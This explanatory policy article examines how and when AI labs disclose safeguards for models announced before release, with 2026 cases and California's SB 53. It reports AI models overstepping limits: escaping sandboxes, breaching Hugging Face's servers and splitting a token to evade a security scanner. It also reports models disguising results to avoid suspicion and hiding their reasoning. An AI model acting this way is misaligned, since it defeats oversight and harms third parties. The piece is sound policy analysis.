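# Disclosing capabilities and safeguards when an AI model is announced before release

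## What a research-stage release is and which documents describe it

In a research-stage release, a developer publishes an AI model's results or samples, or gives limited access to it, before the model is generally available. The release may be a paper, a blog post, a gallery of generated pictures, a mathematical proof, or a preview for a few testers. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

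Someone who reads an announcement like that learns what the model can do, but may also want to know what protects people from it. They would look for this in a safety disclosure, which is a published account of a model's risks, the lab's tests for them and the safeguards in place. Sometimes the disclosure is in the paper. More often it is spread across several documents that different people in the lab wrote at different times, and part of it may not exist yet. To find it, a reader needs to know how a model gets from training to the public and what a lab usually writes along the way.

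### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages. Developers collect and clean training data, then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months of heavy computing. In post-training they refine the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or mathematical solutions that a program can verify. They then integrate one or more models into a usable system, deploy it, and monitor and update it. The stages overlap, and a lab can announce a result from almost any point after pre-training. If it announces one right after post-training, there may not yet be a product or any filters around the model.

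Deployment usually happens in steps. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for practical work, before or without public release. A limited preview for selected customers or testers may follow, and then general release. The internal step can be long. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern internal deployment, gives two examples from OpenAI. Staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and the company finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but went public with it only in early 2024.

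The common definition of internal deployment covers systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes a model as soon as it goes on sale, even if it still writes the lab's training code. They instead count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. Their definition seems better for assessing risk, since selling a model does not reduce its access to the lab's systems.

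A model's safeguards at this stage may differ from those in the public release. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that an internal tool built on such a model would give staff capabilities that the public version lacks. The warning is partly speculative because very little public evidence about internal practice was available. Even a lab that publishes a lot can leave its internal use of a model unclear. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for "internal deployment" of a model, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. It was also unclear whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google,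 which has roughly 185,000 employees.

"Release" is also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model release" to mean making the base model accessible to others, and "system deployment" to mean making a model available for real use with tools attached. Publishing a proof is neither, so a rule triggered by release or deployment may not cover it.

### What outsiders can reach

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual way to describe how open a release is. It sets out six levels, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model), downloadable, and fully open.

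When a model is fully closed, outsiders see only what the developer shows them. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher started out this way. Solaiman notes that developers can cherry-pick the samples in such announcements, for example by showing only animals and human silhouettes, which tells a reader little about the model's biases. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people do little more than type requests and see the answers. An API allows systematic testing and sometimes fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data, while the developer can still log activity and revoke access. Once a model is downloadable, researchers can study it closely, and anyone can remove its content filter. Fully open systems also include their training data and code.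 A developer can restrict access at any level short of fully open to users it selects, as in many limited previews.

Developers cannot always keep access to a model as restricted as they intend. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later. The weights leaked after 12 days. A safety disclosure that relied only on restricted access would have been out of date within two weeks.

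Solaiman also separates access to the model from the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, such as evaluation results and information about training data. A lab can publish that material without giving outsiders access to the model, so keeping a model closed is not by itself a reason to withhold its test results.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a component can also be available but inaccessible in practice. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces) and utility (what the component is good for, for instance in which languages). Its example of resourcing is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone may download. Running the model on one's own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Some outsiders may therefore be unable to afford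 to check an open model's safety, even when a lab points out that they are free to do so.

### The model and the system around it

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and connections to other applications. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

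The boundary between model and system matters for disclosure because many safeguards are in the system around the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes output filters and guardrails as parts of the system, even when the provider sells the whole bundle as a single "model". Suppose a lab writes that its model blocks requests for malware. If training produced that behaviour, it will go wherever the weights go, though later training may remove it. If a filter produced it, the researchers may have run the paper's experiments without the filter, and staff may now be using the model internally without it.

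Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide layers on top of the model. A content filter that testers don't know about, for example, will distort their assessment of the underlying model. Labs therefore distinguish pre-mitigation evaluations, run with safeguards absent or switched off, from post-mitigation evaluations, run with the safeguards that users will encounter.

### The main kinds of safeguard

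A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Some safeguards go into the model itself:

- Data filtering removes dangerous or illegal material before training, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
- Refusal training rewards the model for declining harmful requests.
- In adversarial training, developers attack the model and then train it to resist those attacks.

Others belong to the system or to the terms of use:

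- A classifier is a separate program, often itself a trained model, that checks prompts or outputs and can block the harmful ones.
- Rate limits cap how much one user can generate.
- Access restrictions determine who can use the model at all.
- Monitoring means searching records of use for signs of abuse or, inside a lab, for signs that the model is misbehaving.
- A watermark is a signal hidden in a generated image, recording or text that later identifies it as machine-made.
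- Licences forbid certain uses by contract.

None of these is reliable alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that developers layer them so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy called defence-in-depth. They also report weaknesses in these layers. In developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. For models with downloadable weights, researchers could undo "unlearning", a technique for removing harmful knowledge after training, by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the data before training was more robust.

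Which safeguards matter depends on the release stage. If nobody outside the lab has access to a model, that restriction provides nearly all of the public's protection, and the lab may have built few other safeguards. This can be reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the lab widens access and readers still rely on the old description.

The term "safeguards" can mislead readers. Charnock and colleagues use it only for measures that catch specific violations, such as monitors and classifiers. They call training that shapes the model's behaviour "alignment practices". A lab that follows this usage and reports a test "without safeguards" may have tested a model that still refuses many requests.

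### The documents a lab may publish

Labs vary, and a single PDF sometimes does two of these jobs, but the usual division of labour looks like this:

| Document | Usual author | Purpose | Usual date | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers who did the work | To report a method or finding | When the result is ready, sometimes long before a product | Other researchers |
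| Technical report | The team that built the model | To describe its design, training and benchmark scores | With the announcement | Researchers and engineers |
| Blog post | Research, product and communications staff | To announce the result | The day of the announcement | Press, customers, the public |
| Model card | The team that trained the model | To set out intended uses, test results and limits, briefly | With the model's release | People who will build on the model |
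| System card | Safety and product staff, often with outside testers | To describe the model with its safeguards and the product around it | With the product's release | Customers, safety researchers, policymakers |
| Risk report | Risk specialists, with approval from executives | To judge the overall risk from a company's models | On a schedule | Outside reviewers, regulators, the public |
| Safety framework | Company leadership | To state which tests and safeguards the company plans as capabilities grow | Before the models it governs, with revisions | Regulators, the public, the company's own staff |

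Researchers proposed the model card in 2018. Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises where data, model and product interact. Companies have since used these terms inconsistently. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that Meta's 22 system cards mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank content, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's contained safety tests of new models. Microsoft called its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note, and Google mostly published model cards. Readers who can't find a "system card" for a model may find the same content under another name.

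Safety frameworks are newer. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to producing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier internal ones. Each report must describe the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

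### How the documents come apart

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a lab publishes its latest risk report in February. Its staff start using a new model in March, and in April the lab announces a proof that the model found. The product launches in July with a system card that describes the July version of the model with the July filters in place. Even if the lab has hidden nothing, a reader looking in April for information about the new model's capabilities and safeguards will find only a framework with general plans, a risk report about older models and a paper about mathematics.

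Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap. If the company determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days begin only when the company itself makes that determination, and the requirement would not cover an internal model whose only advance was in chemistry.

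The documents differ in scope as much as in timing. Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic risks, while the company addresses other harms under its usage policy and in separate research. A reader worried about fake sexual images could therefore find nothing about them in a risk report, whatever the lab had done about the problem. Charnock and colleagues observe that a system card tied to one model's release can also leave out internal work that did not feed into that model, and they prefer a standalone report at least every 90 days.

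Different readers may also get different versions of a report, which can differ in content even when both are accurate. Anthropic commits to sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, while the public gets a version in which the company marks each redaction and tries to justify it briefly. Anthropic called its published report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the "external-facing version".

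All this makes it hard to tell an ordinary gap from selective omission, which means leaving out known facts about risks or safeguards in a way that gives a false picture, intentionally or not. A missing passage is weak evidence of selective omission because gaps are so common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, while often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones. For open-weight models, whose users may have no system card, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card with fields for the models a new model is derived from, its safety training, and how far humans verified any feedback from other AI models.

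Image and video generators have even poorer documentation. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audits the public cards for 14 widely used generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), and Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The audit covered only documents, and the paper cautions that a generator without a card may still have safeguards.

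## Choosing when to publish the safety disclosure

A lab that announces a result from an unreleased model also has to decide when to tell readers about the model's risks and safeguards. Laws and company policies set some deadlines but leave the lab a good deal of choice. It could publish when internal deployment starts, when it first says publicly what the model can do, when outsiders first get access, or when the model goes on general release. These dates can be months apart, and some models never reach general release.

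### The case for each date

The argument for publishing when internal deployment starts is that the danger starts then too. Transformer made it in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, after OpenAI disclosed two incidents in one week of July 2026, both with models that the public never had access to. An employee with bad intentions could misuse a model that lacks the usual guardrails, and a model that writes the lab's code could sabotage research on its successors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane that crashes during a test flight and hits people who weren't aboard. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that labs had run internal models without their safeguards, so the tests they publish later may not represent how they have used a model (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).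 Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports on internal use, which would help with this problem.

The drawback of publishing on the day staff start using a model is that the lab knows least about it then. OpenAI's existing tests missed the worst behaviour of its unit-distance model, discussed below, and the company found it only during internal use. A disclosure on the first day would have left that behaviour out. Early publication also shows competitors what the lab has developed.

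If the lab instead publishes the safety disclosure with its first capability claim, it can at least choose the date. By then it has given up keeping the model secret, someone has already written a post about it, and journalists and other researchers are forming their opinion of it. Transformer comes close to endorsing this timing when it points out that OpenAI celebrated a model's mathematics two months before mentioning its misbehaviour.

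A lab that waits for safety tests could lose credit for being first, though. On 8 September 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI announced an unreleased model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own results on related problems, in what Willison calls a hastily published version. Neither side would have wanted to wait three weeks for a safety review. A rule that attached safety duties to capability claims might also encourage labs to keep quiet about capabilities, and the public would then know even less.

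A lab can publish its safety disclosure when it first gives outsiders access to the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations. By then the lab has a definite version of the model to test. People outside the lab can also now misuse the model or be harmed by its errors, and the first users need instructions. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic warned its partners not to let the model work unsupervised where it could do harm that is hard to reverse. But a disclosure at this point comes after the whole period of internal use. It may also look like advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, some researchers thought the decision was a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity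 stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after the harms it had feared did not appear.

Labs traditionally publish the safety disclosure at general release. According to The Decoder, the industry settled after GPT-2 on testing and securing a model, then releasing it with a system card. This timing helps readers because the lab can run post-mitigation evaluations on the finished product. But it also makes readers wait longest, and they may never get a disclosure if the lab decides not to release the model.

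### OpenAI's unit-distance model

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, at a rate of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

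OpenAI published much more about the mathematics than about the model. It released the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and its models' success rates on the problem with different amounts of computing. It described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI did not say who was using the model or which risks staff had tested for, and it described no safeguards. Its closest statement on safety was a general remark that progress like this made it more urgent to align very intelligent systems.

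The next account came 61 days later, on 20 July. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI identified the model as the one that had disproved the conjecture and described what had gone wrong during limited internal use.

One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then uploaded its entry. Earlier models had given up when blocked. In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner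 blocked it for using an authentication token, it split the token in two and reassembled it while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and staff judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. The company restored limited internal access several weeks before 20 July.

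The two posts don't establish what OpenAI knew on 20 May, because OpenAI dated neither the incidents nor the pause. The pause might have come before or after the mathematical announcement. Transformer reports that the GitHub incident apparently happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July, which would put it on or before 11 May, at least nine days before the announcement. OpenAI says in a footnote that it "quickly closed" the GitHub submission, so someone at the company noticed the upload soon after it happened.

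Together, these details suggest that at least one employee knew of the upload when the company announced the proof. They don't establish that this person knew how the model had got out of its sandbox, or that anyone who wrote the mathematics post had heard about it. The evidence shows that the May post was incomplete, but not that the omission was selective.

OpenAI had a decent argument for waiting. Access was limited and monitored, and by July it could report a fix along with the failure. Transformer gives the company credit for taking down a useful model when no law required it. But the GitHub incident had already affected outsiders. Other contestants saw the upload and built on it. Several later record entries cited it, as did an entry by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. The contestants were using the product of a sandbox escape, and nothing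 in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had told them.

### Other announcements before release

Neither the 61-day gap nor full same-day disclosure was typical of 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave eleven named organisations and more than 40 others access for defensive security work, and published a 244-page system card. The card reported misbehaviour during internal use as well as test results. An earlier version of the model had escaped from a sandbox and posted details of its exploit on public websites. In another case, the model used a forbidden method to get an answer, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic added that the final version did such things less often than earlier models. Outsiders learned of the incidents only when access began, but that was also when they learned of the model's abilities.

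OpenAI followed a different order with Astra. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The paper discussed who deserves credit for a machine's proof and how mathematicians might respond, but not the model's safeguards or other risks. Willison (2026) thought the release was fairly transparent because OpenAI included formal proofs and the model's accounts of how it had found them. He wanted to see the prompts too, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

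On 7 August OpenAI warned that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A fuller statement later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a two-week pause in one kind of training and acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Rollout began on 3 September, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) then covered the mathematics as news about a model just being released.

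On 10 August, Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased research version of Claude had improved a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Anthropic described the work in unusual detail. About 60 copies of the model, working as subagents, spent a day and a half on the second attempt and ran 2,400 shell commands, while an employee mostly sent encouragement. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts. Readers could learn something from these details about how long the model will work without supervision. But Anthropic mentioned no safety tests or safeguards, and it didn't say whether anyone or anything was monitoring the commands.

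On 20 November Alpöge claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted a four-page note on his personal website with files in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership shared his view of how to proceed, but the company had made no public comment.

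Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the formal validity of the proof the next day. They compiled all 175,187 files and checked that the theorem in them was the original hypothesis. Outsiders could not examine the model as closely, because press accounts of the note do not mention the model's tests or safeguards.

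| Model | Public capability claim | Safety information in the announcement | First later safety information | Lag | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244-page system card, including incidents from internal use | Not needed | None | Same time, for selected organisations |
| OpenAI's unit-distance model | 20 May 2026 | A general remark about alignment | 20 July: incidents, pause, new monitoring | 61 days | None announced in either post |
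| Astra | 1 August 2026 | None | 7 August: warning about cyber capability | 6 days | From 3 September, 33 days after the claim |
| Unreleased Claude, zeta-function bound | 10 August 2026 | None | Impossible to match, since Anthropic did not name the model | Unknown | None announced |
| Claude, Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | None reported | Impossible to match, for the same reason | Unknown | None announced |

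The lags measure different things. Six days after the Astra results, readers had a warning about one risk, which is much less than a system card provides. Readers can't tell whether an existing risk report covers the research version of Claude. The two Claude announcements were 102 days apart, and it is unclear whether they involved the same version.

The dates also don't separate careful companies from careless ones, because the same company may disclose safeguards with one announcement and not with another. Anthropic published 244 pages in April but nothing on safeguards in August. The difference was that outsiders got access to Mythos but not to the research model. Anthropic seems to publish a system card when it gives outsiders access, and to treat a mathematical result as ordinary science news. OpenAI had a similar habit before May. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on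 20 February, reported attempts at ten research problems by a model that was still in training, and included no section on safety.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In OpenAI's second, more serious July incident, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. It disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached some of its systems, and that it did not yet know which language model the agent used (Willison, 2026).

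OpenAI later published a timeline in a technical report. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with certain safeguards switched off so that the result would show the models' full capabilities. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for material that would help them with the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack and informed Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

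Two days from detection to publication is fast. The OpenAI (2026) post of 21 July was openly preliminary and needed additions within a week. It described one of the models involved as an even more capable "pre-release" model. On 28 July the company explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used credentials for four accounts on four other services. Quick disclosure caused some confusion, but defenders could still learn from the first post what sort of attack was now possible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's collaboration while insisting that no single company would solve AI safety "working in secret".

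Outside pressure probably helped persuade OpenAI to disclose the rest. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI posted on its own site what Fortune (2026) called a "seven-bullet-point update". OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it attributed the incident mainly to the research prototype.

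The timeline in the technical report also shows how much a lab can miss. By 26 May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages meant, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Changing the publication date alone would not have fixed this, because a lab can't disclose what its own safety staff haven't heard about.

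The timing also affects how one should read the post about the unit-distance model. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day it told Hugging Face about the break-in, and wrote there that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. A day later, OpenAI explained that the safeguards in that post were "intentionally not enabled" during the hacking test. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the company's most capable internal models were now under control. OpenAI did not make clear in its July posts whether the research prototype and the unit-distance model were the same.

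### Whether a mathematical result needs a safety section

One can object that this is too much to ask of a geometry paper. A theorem about points in the plane doesn't hurt anyone, mathematicians can check it without knowing what filters the model had, and a paragraph about biological weapons would be out of place in the paper.

This objection seems right for the proof itself, and the companion paper didn't need to discuss sandboxes. It also works for a narrow program that can only search for formal proofs, where one sentence saying so would be enough. But OpenAI presented its result as news about a model and stressed that the model was general-purpose. It told readers that the capabilities "matter beyond mathematics" and named biology, engineering and medicine among the fields that could benefit. If a company encourages readers to infer from a proof that its model could do useful work in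 biology, it can't reasonably object when they infer that the model could also do harmful work.

In a later post, OpenAI said it had designed the model to keep working on its own for very long periods, and it blamed the same persistence for the sandbox escape. Mythos improved in mathematics and cybersecurity at the same time. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On a test with vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. For Astra, the cyber warning came within a week of the proofs.

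Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a more general version of this argument. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, appeared on 22 November, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. Pachocki published the logarithm of OpenAI's figures, which is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that "transformative capabilities" emerged in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking proofs. If he is right, a striking mathematical result suggests that the model has improved in many areas, including some that nobody has tested yet.

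The figures don't prove that much, because lower perplexity and better mathematics may only have coincided, as the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. A good mathematical proof is therefore a reason to test a model for other dangerous abilities, but not evidence that it has them.

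Some mathematics also bears directly on security. One of Astra's ten results concerned the closest vector problem, which is related to the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. That result was reassuring because it showed that a problem is hard to solve even approximately. But Willison notes that a few days earlier Anthropic had announced cryptographic weaknesses it found with Mythos Preview.

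A research announcement about a general-purpose model should discuss safety, at least briefly. This discussion could go in the blog post instead of the mathematical paper, as long as the paper links to the post.

### Models that may never be released

Pachocki's essay calls on developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and to red-team (attack to find flaws in) safety cases for them "by the time they are first used", with shared standards of transparency. He is a senior person at a lab that has often published later, and he is asking for safety work at the start of internal deployment. He does not specify which parts the public should see. International Business Times, citing Reuters, adds that he did not say what milestone would allow developers to go past his proposed limits, or who would verify it.

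He acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Microsoft soon published a figure of 0.819 for its own model. Anthropic did not publish one, and thezvi suggests that securities law may be part of the reason, since the company had just gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. A lab that expects such a restriction could publish before it begins. The essay covered capabilities, and OpenAI described the safeguards around its models in a separate account that month.

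Two days after the essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and some thought the companies should stop training them.

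This account warrants some caution because Mills doesn't identify the models or cite test results, and employees who lose an argument inside a company have a motive to continue it outside. But she has many sources for a story of this kind, and the companies, in the replies she quotes, don't deny the substance. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

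If that is the company's view, general release and outside access are both poor triggers for disclosure. The research prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a requirement to publish a system card at launch would never have applied to it. If labs start keeping their best models permanently to themselves, the public would hear about those models mainly through proofs and other achievements, and about their dangers from anonymous employees.

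### Publishing in stages

A lab can disclose safety information in stages, with a short statement alongside its first capability claim, a fuller account when outsiders get access, and a system card at general release. It can publish the short statement before testing is finished. On 20 May OpenAI could have written that a limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring, which safety tests it had and had not run, whether it knew of any serious incident, and when it expected to publish more. If staff were still investigating the GitHub upload, it could have said so without revealing the vulnerability.

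Labs already publish provisional results in mathematics. On 14 February OpenAI released its attempts at the First Proof problems before experts had finished checking them, and initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct. Six days later it announced that the answer was wrong. Nobody seems to have thought it should have withheld all ten attempts until it was certain. A provisional safety statement is riskier than a provisional proof because readers may rely on it, so it needs to be dated and to say clearly what is still untested.

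Incidents need a separate, faster schedule. When a model's actions affect people outside the lab, those people need to know within days, whether or not the lab has announced the model or plans to. If the lab never announces a model, there is no capability claim to attach a statement to, so only regular reports on internal use, of these options, would give the public any information about it.

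## What laws, public commitments and company policies require before release

None of the main laws or public commitments on frontier AI requires a lab to publish a safety disclosure just because it has announced what an unreleased model can do. Most apply once someone outside the company can use the model. A few apply earlier. A lab may have to notify a regulator or send it a confidential summary while the model is still internal, and California prohibits labs from misleading the public about catastrophic risk at any stage.

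### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

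The main public duty under SB 53 depends on whether a developer "deploys" a model, which means giving access "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count, so a lab can send an unreleased model to outside red-teamers without publishing anything. If the lab gives the same model to a law firm that uses it to draft contracts and also sends back comments, the primary purpose is unclear, and SB 53 contains no test for determining it.

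Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work, which looks like use rather than evaluation. Assuming the model was above the computing threshold, Anthropic probably had to publish something that day, though much less than the 244 pages it released. OpenAI's unit-distance model was different because OpenAI didn't announce any outside access in either of its posts. The mathematicians who checked the model's proof could do so without access to the model.

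The developer must post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a model. The report must give the company's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card. The developer must post a new report for a substantially modified model, but each large developer defines in its framework what counts as substantial.

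Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature dropped some of an earlier bill's requirements for disclosing tests. A large developer has to summarise its findings but does not have to describe the tests in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

For models that stay inside the company, SB 53 requires separate, confidential reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company can't simply avoid this duty by making no assessment, because it must also publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

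The ban on misleading statements applies even before a model is deployed, so it matters most for a research-stage release. No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. If a lab wrote in a post about a mathematical proof that the model had no dangerous hacking ability, but its own tests had found the opposite, it would be in breach even if no outsider had ever used the model.

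A post that leaves out safety contains no statement about risk, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. Selective omission is a harder case, because a lab that reported three tests its model passed and left out the one it failed could well have misled readers without writing anything untrue. The lab could defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalties, at most $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

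The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Fake sexual images, cloned voices and most fraud fall outside this definition. This ban would not cover a lab's lie about the watermark on its video generator, though other laws against deception might.

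The threshold for reporting incidents is high too. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It otherwise covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, and only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified, since OpenAI's agents damaged another company's security but injured nobody. It would depend on how far the agents had deceived OpenAI.

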